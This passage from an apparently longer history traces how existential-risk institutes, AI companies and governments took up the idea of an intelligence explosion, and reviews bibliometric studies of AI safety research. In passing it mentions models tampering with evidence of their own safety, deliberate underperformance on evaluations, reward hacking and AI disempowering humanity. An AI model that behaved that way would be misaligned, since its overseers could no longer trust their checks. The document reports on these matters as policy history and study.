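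A scandal made matters worse in January 2023, when Bostrom learned that Émile P. Torres, a critic of longtermism, had found an email Bostrom sent to the Extropians in 1996. In it he wrote that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to illustrate how readers would take this. Bostrom published the email himself with an apology. The university suspended him while it investigated, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere.

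Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and that the email had nothing to do with the closure. Oxford hasn't contradicted him, but its three-sentence statement mentions a regular review of "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and gives no particular reason for the closure. The head of the faculty declined to speak to Ough.

The case against the faculty is much better documented than the case for it, because FHI's staff gave interviews and wrote a history. But Sandberg lists among FHI's own failures that it "did not invest enough in university politics", and that it kept its informal ways after it had grown too large for them. The Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventional body in the same faculty, outlived FHI, which suggests that the faculty's rules alone did not make such work impossible. Nobody on either side has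 said that the university objected to research on superintelligence as such.

### Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute

Two later institutes focused on existential risk from the start, and their founders came from different backgrounds. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. Nine years earlier, Rees had placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond the "visionary fringe". Tallinn had recently matched donations to the Singularity Institute. Sandberg calls CSER a sibling of FHI. Ó hÉigeartaigh travelled between the two and became CSER's first executive director.

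Cambridge announced the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in November 2012 with an article headed "Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future". The article begins with Good's 1965 paper on an intelligence explosion. Good had studied mathematics at Cambridge, which made him a natural choice for a local story. CSER's scope also included biotechnology and climate change.

The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 with Tallinn, the computer scientist Viktoriya Krakovna and the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people who worried about the long-term dangers of AI. Members of FHI took part, and according to Timelines Wiki, MIRI helped organise it. Elon Musk then gave FLI $10 million for research, and FHI's researchers received $1.8 million in the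 first round of grants.

Around the time of the meeting, FLI published an open letter asking for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The letter does not mention a singularity, superintelligence or extinction, and many people who build AI signed it. The accompanying research agenda briefly raises the possibility of an intelligence explosion among its longer-term questions. People could support the letter's request whether or not they expected such an explosion.

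The overlap between all these groups comes down largely to a few individuals.

| Person | Early singularity circles | Existential-risk institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Extropian, founder of SL4 and the Singularity Institute | Speaker at FHI's 2008 conference, writer on its blog |
| Nick Bostrom | Extropian, chair of the World Transhumanist Association | Founder and director of FHI |
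| Anders Sandberg | Extropian, endorsed the Singularity Institute in 2004 | Researcher at FHI, 2006–2024 |
| Robin Hanson | Extropian, organiser of the 1998 discussion of Vinge | Research associate of FHI |
| Eric Drexler | Extropian, co-founder of the Foresight Institute | Researcher at FHI from 2011 |
| Jaan Tallinn | Matched donations to the Singularity Institute in 2010–2011 | Co-founder of CSER and FLI |

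Most of the people who later worked at these places have no entry in the left-hand column. FHI's biologists and insurance researchers did not need one, nor did Rees, Price or Martin. The singularity circles supplied several founders and many of the first ideas about AI. Much of the money for the early work at Oxford came from universities, insurers and a philanthropist interested in the 21st century as a whole.

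### What institutes leave out of their own histories

An institute's history of itself is likely to favour the institute. Sandberg warns that his account "will not be unbiased, nor complete", and he overstates FHI's role when he lists existential risk, astronomical waste and differential technological development (slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones) among the concepts "originally invented at FHI". Bostrom had published all three by 2003, two years before FHI existed, and Sandberg says elsewhere in the report that the paper on astronomical waste predates FHI. He also dates a photograph of the Puerto Rico meeting to 2016, but the meeting was in 2015.

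Outside accounts are not always independent either. Ough's article discloses that its publisher, the magazine *Asterisk*, receives money from Open Philanthropy, which was FHI's largest funder. Timelines Wiki relies heavily on MIRI's own announcements, and it credits Yudkowsky with founding Overcoming Bias in one entry and Hanson with launching it in another.

Influence through private conversation is harder to trace. When Sandberg moved to Oxford, he and Bostrom both lodged in the house of the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose comparison of two nuclear wars Bostrom used to explain why extinction matters so much. They must have talked, but no one recorded their conversations. Mailing lists preserve some discussions, but only among people who posted to them.

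Two interests can also occur together without one causing the other. The founder of the everything-list, a forum about the theory that all possible universes exist, noticed that many people from the Singularity Institute had been reading the list for years. In *everything-list and the Singularity*, the founder reports a very strong correlation between interest in the two subjects. The founder had also been interested in the singularity before starting the list. The same sort of person may have enjoyed both. If so, some of those who came to existential risk through the Extropians might have found it anyway.

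Some recruits came to MIRI through fan fiction, a route that no founding statement mentions. From 2010 to 2015, Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long story in which Harry is a keen student of scientific method. At least four of MIRI's major donors in 2013 had first come across the institute through it.

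## Case histories: AI companies and governments that took up the idea

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all written or spoken about the dangers of very capable AI before they set out to build it. Their theses, blog posts and emails make it possible to trace the idea of an intelligence explosion step by step, though the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

### DeepMind and the investor at the Summit

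Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, already knew people interested in the singularity. According to the encyclopedia entry *Shane Legg*, he had worked at WebMind, a start-up founded by Ben Goertzel, who later became the Singularity Institute's director of research. Legg then studied theoretical models of superintelligent machines with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter and finished a doctoral thesis called "Machine Super Intelligence" in 2008.

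In the thesis, Legg treats intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He measures it by averaging an agent's success over every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. Humans have no special place on this scale, so a superintelligent machine is one that scores far higher than they do. He warns that such a machine would have almost absolute power, but says careful preparation might avert a disaster. The Singularity Institute's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize for his research. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, a year after DeepMind began, Legg called badly built AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease.

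Legg and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in August 2010. Hassabis has said in interviews that they wanted to meet Peter Thiel, one of the Summit's backers, because few other investors would consider a company that had no product and aimed to build general intelligence. At a party at Thiel's house, Hassabis talked to him about chess instead of pitching the company, and Thiel invited the founders back. The journalist Cade Metz writes in *Genius Makers* (2021) that Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel. Thiel's venture fund then invested about £1.4 million.

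The evidence that the Summit led to Thiel's investment in DeepMind is strong, since several of the people involved give much the same account. It is less clear that DeepMind needed the Summit, because Hassabis had already picked out Thiel and might have reached him some other way, or found a different investor a year later.

Jaan Tallinn, another Singularity Institute donor, played a smaller role in funding DeepMind than people sometimes claim. According to a comment evidently by Tallinn in the online discussion *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, his fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1%. Elon Musk also invested, and said in 2014 that he had wanted to keep an eye on AI rather than make money. People who feared superintelligence had therefore helped to finance a company that was trying to build it. Google, one of the richest companies in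 the world, bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, and the founders asked for an ethics board as part of the deal.

### OpenAI and the fear of Google

In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised the same book in a February 2015 blog post, "Machine intelligence, part 1". He wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Like Yudkowsky and Bostrom, he thought such a machine could wipe people out without hating them.

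In the second part, published the following month, Altman asked governments to regulate the technology. Among other things, he suggested requiring human approval before each new round of software self-improvement, which would regulate the feedback loop itself. He proposed this nine months before he and others announced OpenAI.

In private emails, Altman was less confident that anyone could hold the technology back. On 25 May 2015 he told Musk he had been wondering whether people could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". In the email, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he concluded that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In the longer text in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding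 the technology for the world and staff earning what they might at a start-up.

A month later Altman sent Musk a plan. Its mission, as Tech Emails quotes it from the exhibits in *Musk v. Altman*, was to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". The Decoder's *A 2015 email from Sam Altman to Elon Musk* reports that Altman also proposed a small elite team and five people to govern it, including Musk and himself, and that Musk agreed to everything. Altman and Greg Brockman planned to raise $100 million. According to OpenAI, Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless", but the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

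The founders kept using the idea after the launch. In January 2016 Musk's colleagues discussed an article arguing that publishing everything would be reckless if AI could improve itself suddenly, in a "hard takeoff". OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, replied that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk answered "Yup". The argument about a hard takeoff therefore helped to justify secrecy at OpenAI, although secrecy also had commercial advantages. In 2017, when Musk wanted control of a new for-profit arm, Sutskever and Brockman did not want to create an "AGI dictatorship" under him, and reminded him that OpenAI existed partly to prevent one under Hassabis.

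This is the best documented of the three founding stories. The emails date from the time, and the writers had no obvious reason to expect strangers to read them. But they are a selective record of the founders' motives, because OpenAI released some to defend itself in a lawsuit, Musk's lawyers obtained others to attack it, and neither side was trying to trace the history of the singularity idea. Altman's emails also mix a fear of superintelligence with a fear of Google, and a founder can want to beat Google for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

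### Anthropic and effective altruism

Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues in 2021. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, traces his interest in AI to biology rather than to the singularity. He entered the field in 2014 because he expected AI to speed up the search for treatments, though the risks made him doubt whether he should work on it. In 2016 he co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which dealt with accidents in ordinary machine learning, such as a cleaning robot that learns to hide a mess instead of removing it.

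His ties to people who worried about an intelligence explosion are nevertheless old and well documented. Amodei joined a call between Holden Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute in 2011. When Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist funder co-founded by Karnofsky, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Amodei was one of its technical advisers, that he and Karnofsky shared a house, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million, and Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, took part. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's companies, which also had close ties to effective altruism, invested about $500 million.

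These facts show who knew whom and who funded the company, but not that Dario Amodei had adopted his investors' beliefs. Daniela Amodei has since said that she does not call herself an effective altruist. The movement's money mattered most in Anthropic's first two years, because later investors included Google and Amazon.

Amodei says the company was meant to start a "Race to the Top", in which careful practices attract good staff and competitors adopt the same practices to keep up. He admits that this strategy has a tension, because a leading company has more influence over the others but "being ahead also accelerates the field". Altman had argued similarly in 2015 that if somebody was going to build AI anyway, it had better be the right people. Each company thus became one of the rivals that the next company's founders could cite as a reason for starting it.

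### Putting the feedback loop into a rule

All three companies now have a safety framework, a document that lists abilities that would make a model more dangerous and the precautions the company would then take. Each framework lists the ability to do AI research, along with the ability to help with biological weapons and similar threats. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines catastrophic risks in a footnote as the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

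Anthropic has rewritten this threshold several times, according to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). In March 2025 the company split it into two levels, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, replaced both levels with a threshold that a model meets if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April the company clarified that it meant progress in what AI can do, not the productivity of its researchers.

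The distinction matters because, as research gets harder, doubling the work may not double the pace. The current version includes an example. If a company uses three times as much computing power in an ordinary year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, it achieves a ninefold gain. At twice the usual pace, it would make two such years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for every danger it tracks. In May 2026 the company still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* instead has one level for AI that speeds up research and another for AI that takes it over. Some of its precautions refer to a five-step scale from the research organisation RAND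 that rates how well a company protects its models against theft. On that scale, level 3 should stop criminal gangs, and level 4 should stop most operations by the best state hackers.

| Company | Threshold for AI that does AI research | What reaching it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or the company will "observe or expect" double the usual rate of progress, plausibly because of automation | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, tests of the models' alignment, reports that outsiders review |
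| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | As much help as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Stronger security, and no release until safeguards are sufficient |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | A "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
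| Google DeepMind, acceleration (September 2025) | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of AI | Security at about RAND level 3, and a review of the case for safety |
| Google DeepMind, automation (September 2025) | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | Security at about RAND level 4, and a review before large-scale use even inside the company |

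Only OpenAI's Critical level leads to a halt, and it is by far the hardest to reach. Based on the figures in Anthropic's example, progress at five times the usual pace would be a gain of about 59,000-fold in a year. Anthropic sets an earlier threshold with weaker consequences. Google DeepMind's first level has no numerical threshold, so the company has considerable freedom to decide when it has reached that level.

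Anthropic's definition comes closest to I. J. Good's idea because the doubling counts only if the trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration". This condition distinguishes a feedback loop from a one-off speedup. None of the companies uses the word "singularity" in these rules.

The companies mostly judge for themselves whether they have reached a threshold. The critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.5 names outside evaluators for biology, hacking and deliberate underperformance, but none for self-improvement. It also objects that OpenAI has never defined the safeguards that would let it resume work after reaching the Critical level.

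### Anthropic reaches its threshold

Until February 2026, Anthropic also had a policy that committed it to pausing if it could not keep the risk acceptable, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Semafor reports that Anthropic dropped the pledge, and that an executive thought it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's stated reason is that if careful companies stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. The company says it remains free to pause, and it has kept some commitments that apply when it is confident its competitors are doing the same.

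Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations to the industry, which are far more demanding and which it does not promise to meet unilaterally. It recommends that a developer at the research threshold be able to argue convincingly that even its chief executive could not misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also allow for the possibility that the models have tampered with the evidence of their own safety.

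In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic warned that the company's work was heading toward recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2026) described their essay as a call for an industrywide pause. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports it more cautiously, as saying that the world should keep open the option to slow down or pause. In August, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold but was less sure of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

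The nonprofit evaluator METR, which had access to unpublished data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in a filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared successive versions of the filing and found that the company based this statement on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In a report dated 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold by itself.

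Anthropic went public nine days after the filing. Reaching the threshold did not require it to stop anything, and in April it had already launched some of the security projects on the list. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news brief, reports that the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned the company for racing toward AI that can build itself.

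Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, predicted in August that a company whose model crossed a line in a seemingly harmless way would change the line or find some other way to ignore it. Anthropic instead declared that it had crossed its threshold, and on 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current. But Anthropic can cross this threshold without slowing down, which makes it a much weaker restraint than the one the company had a year earlier. Outsiders also can't check the forecasts behind the decision, because Anthropic withheld them.

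### From a one-sentence statement to bills and accords

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence asks the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Altman, Hassabis, Legg and Amodei signed it, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement gives no reason why AI might cause extinction, so people could sign it whether or not they believed in an intelligence explosion.

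The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, responded on 12 June that the alarm bells about AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it", that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and that the world must take them seriously. He was plainly referring to the statement, so the link is strong. He slightly overstated it, since the statement listed the two dangers together as priorities but did not call them equal. He also welcomed the idea of an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but no such agency has been created.

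The British government took more practical steps after the statement. In a speech in October 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted it in full, mentioned the possibility of losing control to a "super intelligence", and announced a state AI Safety Institute to test new models. He also had other reasons to act, since ChatGPT had become famous the previous winter and he wanted a leading role for Britain after Brexit. In June he had announced an international summit on AI safety, so the statement may have reinforced a policy he already favoured.

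American politicians have since put the field's vocabulary into bills. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar unveiled a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a federal agency has set rules. The agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the ban would face dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, much as they would for illegally developing nuclear weapons. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) both describe the agency as a new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

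The bill's definition is much broader than Bostrom's. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call that artificial general intelligence. A second part covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors themselves describe AI already in use as having traits the bill would ban.

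The magazine also reports that in November Casar described a narrower measure, a ban on recursive self-improvement, as a priority for the next Congress. It would target the process Good described and leave other capable systems alone. Such a ban would still be hard to write, because programmers already use AI to build AI every day, and lawmakers would have to say how much human direction is enough. In his November essay, Amodei similarly calls for legislation to include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", although he considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

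The White House adopted the term "Super Intelligence" but took a far milder course. On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord whose terms include internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed it up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Governments can evidently use the same concept whether they want to ban the technology or get it first.

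The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, came closer to the original argument in a speech on 30 November, which the UK Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He warned that a tipping point could be near at which AI improves itself without human direction. He asked nations to agree that humans must always stay in control, and said that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and independent checks. In September a parliamentary committee had asked for a British law on AI, but Business Quarter reported in early December that Burnham wanted international principles first. So far the speech has led to a diplomatic aim and a new Cabinet committee, but no legislation. Sanders's bill has not become law either.

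### Did the warnings hold AI back or speed it up?

Defenders of the companies can point to the frameworks, outside evaluators and published risk reports, which few people would have expected from a software business in 2010. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Founders who feared catastrophe also had a reason to hire safety researchers before customers or regulators asked them to.

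On the opposite reading, the warnings drew talent and money into building what people feared. Altman gave this reading some support in February 2023, when he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind find money when few took AGI seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing an opponent, but the DeepMind story and his own emails are consistent with what he wrote. The plan to build AI before Google did makes sense only for someone who thinks AI will be extraordinarily powerful.

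The evidence on why the companies were founded better supports the second reading, while the evidence on what they did afterwards better supports the first. Both can be true, since the same fear can lead people to join a race and to proceed more carefully once they are in it. Caution and competition conflicted most directly over Anthropic's pledge to pause, and competitive concerns prevailed. OpenAI has kept a rule that would halt development, but its threshold is so high that the rule has had little chance to restrain anyone.

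The case histories can't show how much faster AI arrived as a result. Hinton's group in Toronto started the boom in neural networks in 2012 with no help from the Singularity Institute, and researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Without DeepMind or OpenAI, other people might have built similar systems a few years later, or perhaps almost as soon.

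The companies in this section were chosen because their founders took up the idea, which makes the idea look more necessary than it may have been. Meta spent billions of dollars on large AI models while its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, dismissed the fear of extinction as "preposterously ridiculous". The company still named its new AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025.

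## What counts of papers, citations and grants show

Histories of AI safety that focus on famous books and companies leave out most people in the field, including those who joined with no interest in a singularity. Counts of papers, co-authors and grants include these people, but the results depend heavily on what the person counting chooses to look for.

### Dung beetles and human extinction

In his 2013 paper on existential risk, Bostrom reported a search of Scopus, a large database of academic papers. It found 900 papers on dung beetles but fewer than 50 on "human extinction". He took this as a sign that scholars were neglecting the subject.

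Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods repeated the search in March 2020 for *Calamity Theory*, a book critical of the field. They found only a few more papers on human extinction than Bostrom had, but 7,166 on genocide. Particular dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered bioweapons, also had enormous literatures. Schuster and Woods argued that Bostrom had searched for his own terms and overlooked people who study mass death under other names. The objection is fair for nuclear war, which Bostrom lists as an existential risk. It is weaker for genocide, which his definition excludes, although Schuster and Woods object to that exclusion too.

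They also searched another database, JSTOR, and got 66,809 results for "human extinction", more than for genocide and about half as many as for "extinction" alone. Most writing about extinction concerns animals, so the search probably caught any text that contained both words. Counts of the literature on human extinction vary from fewer than 50 items to more than 66,000, depending on where and how you search.

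### Who cites whom on existential risk

To avoid relying on a single phrase, Shackelford and colleagues in Cambridge asked volunteer researchers to mark which papers were relevant to existential risk, and used a machine-learning model to help find more. Their bibliography, published in 2020, depends on what the volunteers consider relevant, but it can include a paper that never uses the term "existential risk".

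In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) went back to searching for phrases and found 3,437 documents that mention "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". They linked documents that cite the same works, giving less weight to works that many other documents also cite. They then removed documents with few links, as well as clusters on unrelated subjects, such as the risk an illness poses to one person. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

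The literature grew from about ten documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, and the Cambridge bibliography shows a similar trend. AI accounts for the most papers, with climate change a close second. Nuclear war has no cluster because most research on it doesn't share references with the rest of the literature. This supports Schuster and Woods. "Existential risk" here describes a group of people who read the same authors, and the group excludes many who study how humanity could die out.

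One of the ten clusters is about transhumanism. Jehn and colleagues attribute its presence partly to the transhumanist ties of early researchers such as Bostrom. But the cluster is weak evidence that the idea of a singularity influenced the research, since many of its papers discuss whether to alter people biologically so that they behave more morally.

Bostrom's 2002 paper, the 2008 volume he edited with Ćirković, and *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord stand out in citations and in the database's own relevance score. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has more citations than any of them and is the closest of the four to Good's idea, so its rank suggests that the idea reached a wide academic audience. But people also cite a book to borrow a definition or to disagree with it, and the AI cluster includes several papers arguing that the danger from AI is overstated.

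### How fast AI safety grew

Juric, Sandic and Brcic made an early count of this narrower field in *AI safety* (2020). They searched papers published from 1985 to 2019 for eleven topics and found that research had increased significantly since 2015. The topics included value alignment and reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what people wanted, but not superintelligence or the singularity.

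Most of the growth came from research on explaining AI systems' decisions. Juric and colleagues attributed this growth mainly to near-term uses in transport, medicine and robotics. Reward hacking and methods for safely interrupting a machine, which they considered more relevant to the long term, got less attention. They also warned that many interesting ideas appeared only in blogs and their comments, and that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work. Their count therefore misses much of the research closest to the singularity tradition.

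A later review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), found increasing growth since 2016 and attributed it partly to the spread of deep learning. The years 2015 and 2016 also followed Bostrom's book, the Puerto Rico conference and Musk's $10 million, so we can't tell from the dates alone which of these mattered most.

### A genealogy of AI safety

The most ambitious count is a "genealogy" of AI safety released in July 2026. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as grants, important papers and the founding of institutes, and assigns them to 129 actors and 18 research directions. A separate search for preprints using the field's typical phrases found 351 in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025, counting each paper once.

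According to the genealogy, the field moved from philosophy to experiments. Work on "foundations and strategy", which includes the mathematics of ideal agents and broad reasoning about humanity's future, made up 67% of events from 2005 to 2013 but 6% from 2024 to 2026. Technical safety research made up about 60% of events in the later period.

The 67% before 2014 represents six of only nine events in the dataset, and the 6% since 2024 represents about five of 82, not counting grants and other payments. The older kind of work has not obviously shrunk, but the rest of the field has grown far larger.

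The author warns that event counts measure how many events somebody recorded, which may differ from how many happened. Recent years come from detailed searches of original documents, while the years up to 2015 come mostly from retrospectives, which mention only what later seemed important. Part of the apparent growth therefore comes from how the author collected the data. For the same reason, the counts of organisations founded in 2024 (24, the most in the dataset) and 2025 (seven) are only a rough guide.

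The starting date is a more serious problem for anyone interested in the singularity. The dataset dates both its first entry, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and MIRI to 2005, the year MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, turned to AI risk. This leaves out MIRI's first five years, Yudkowsky's mailing lists, *Creating Friendly AI* and Bostrom's 2002 paper. Someone who knew only this dataset would think the field began with academic philosophers.

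### Where the money came from

The genealogy also lists 79 individual grants worth about $764 million. Almost none of that money dates from before 2014, about $128 million dates from 2014 to 2019, and about $335 million dates from 2024 onward.

| Source | Grants, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 177 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 144 |
| Other philanthropies | 95 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 159 |
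| ARIA, a British research agency | 74 |
| Other governments and public agencies | 106 |
| Companies' joint AI Safety Fund | 9 |

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Jaan Tallinn, both have old ties to the singularity circles and together account for about 42% of the total. Governments account for about 44%, nearly all of it since 2023. A government can fund tests of whether a model can help hackers without expecting an intelligence explosion, so the field now depends less on donors who expect one.

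The total is approximate. Some government figures, such as Canada's 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, are budgets for several years ahead, not money already spent. Open Philanthropy's share is $177 million if you add up the listed grants but about $305 million if you use its annual totals. The label "safety" can also cover different things. Most of the $43 million that Open Philanthropy's accounts assign to technical safety in 2017 was its grant to OpenAI.

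Grant totals also leave out what companies spend on their own staff. The genealogy found only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, but 657 preprints on the subject in 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind do much of this research themselves. Grant totals also exclude the roughly $268 million that investors put into start-ups selling safety and security products.

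### Two groups that seldom write together

AI ethics is a neighbouring field that studies harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examined how often AI ethics researchers write papers with AI safety researchers. They presented the study in 2026 at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

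Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve other conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords and 609 both. They then drew a network linking any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out authors with a single paper.

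Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Measured here as the share of collaborations that join two people from the same field, it was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the two fields counts against each field separately but only once in the total. Out of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of the collaborations would have been between the two fields.

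Connectivity measures how easily one researcher can be reached from another through a chain of co-authors. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. The divide therefore makes a moderate difference.

They also found that the 1% of authors with the most collaborators lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the two fields. They call these links fragile because none of the shortest chains pass through the top 1% once the 100 best-connected authors are removed. But with shuffled labels, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains, and removing the 100 best-connected authors had the same effect. Most of this concentration therefore arises because a few people write papers with many others, and it has little to do with safety and ethics.

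The homophily figure also depends on how the calculation handled authors who matched keywords from both fields. They make up slightly more than half of the network, 2,328 of 4,564 authors. The three percentages fit together exactly if every collaborator belongs to one field or the other, which suggests that the calculation either left the mixed authors out or assigned each to a side. If it left them out, it excluded the people most likely to connect the two groups, and the divide is narrower than 83.1% implies.

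AI safety researchers may have separate co-authors because their field grew from its own roots in the singularity circles, or because people specialised, as they do in most sciences. You can't tell which from a co-authorship network that begins in 2020, and historians disagree about the reasons for the split.

### What the papers are about

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared what AI ethics and AI safety papers write about. They collected 1,770 ethics papers from the two main conferences on the subject. AI safety has no equivalent conference, so they took 383 papers from an earlier review and 1,397 from individual researchers and the websites of 35 organisations, including MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the contrast between the fields may therefore come from comparing conference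 papers with the output of laboratories.

One of the two researchers read every title and abstract in random order and assigned each paper up to three risks from a prepared list. Words typical of the ethics papers included "injustice" and "recourse" (a way to challenge a decision). Those typical of the safety papers included "catastrophic", but also technical terms for bugs and for data unlike a system's training data. The safety papers most often discussed badly specified systems, such as models that fit their training data too closely or tests that measure the wrong thing.

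Parts of the older argument remain. Recursive self-improvement is one of 56 specific risks on the safety list, but hardly any ethics papers discuss it. Instrumental goals, the useful steps that Bostrom thought almost any machine would pursue, are among the most frequent risks in one of the larger categories. The accumulative risks that Kasirzadeh proposed as an alternative to a sudden takeover are also among the most frequent in that category.

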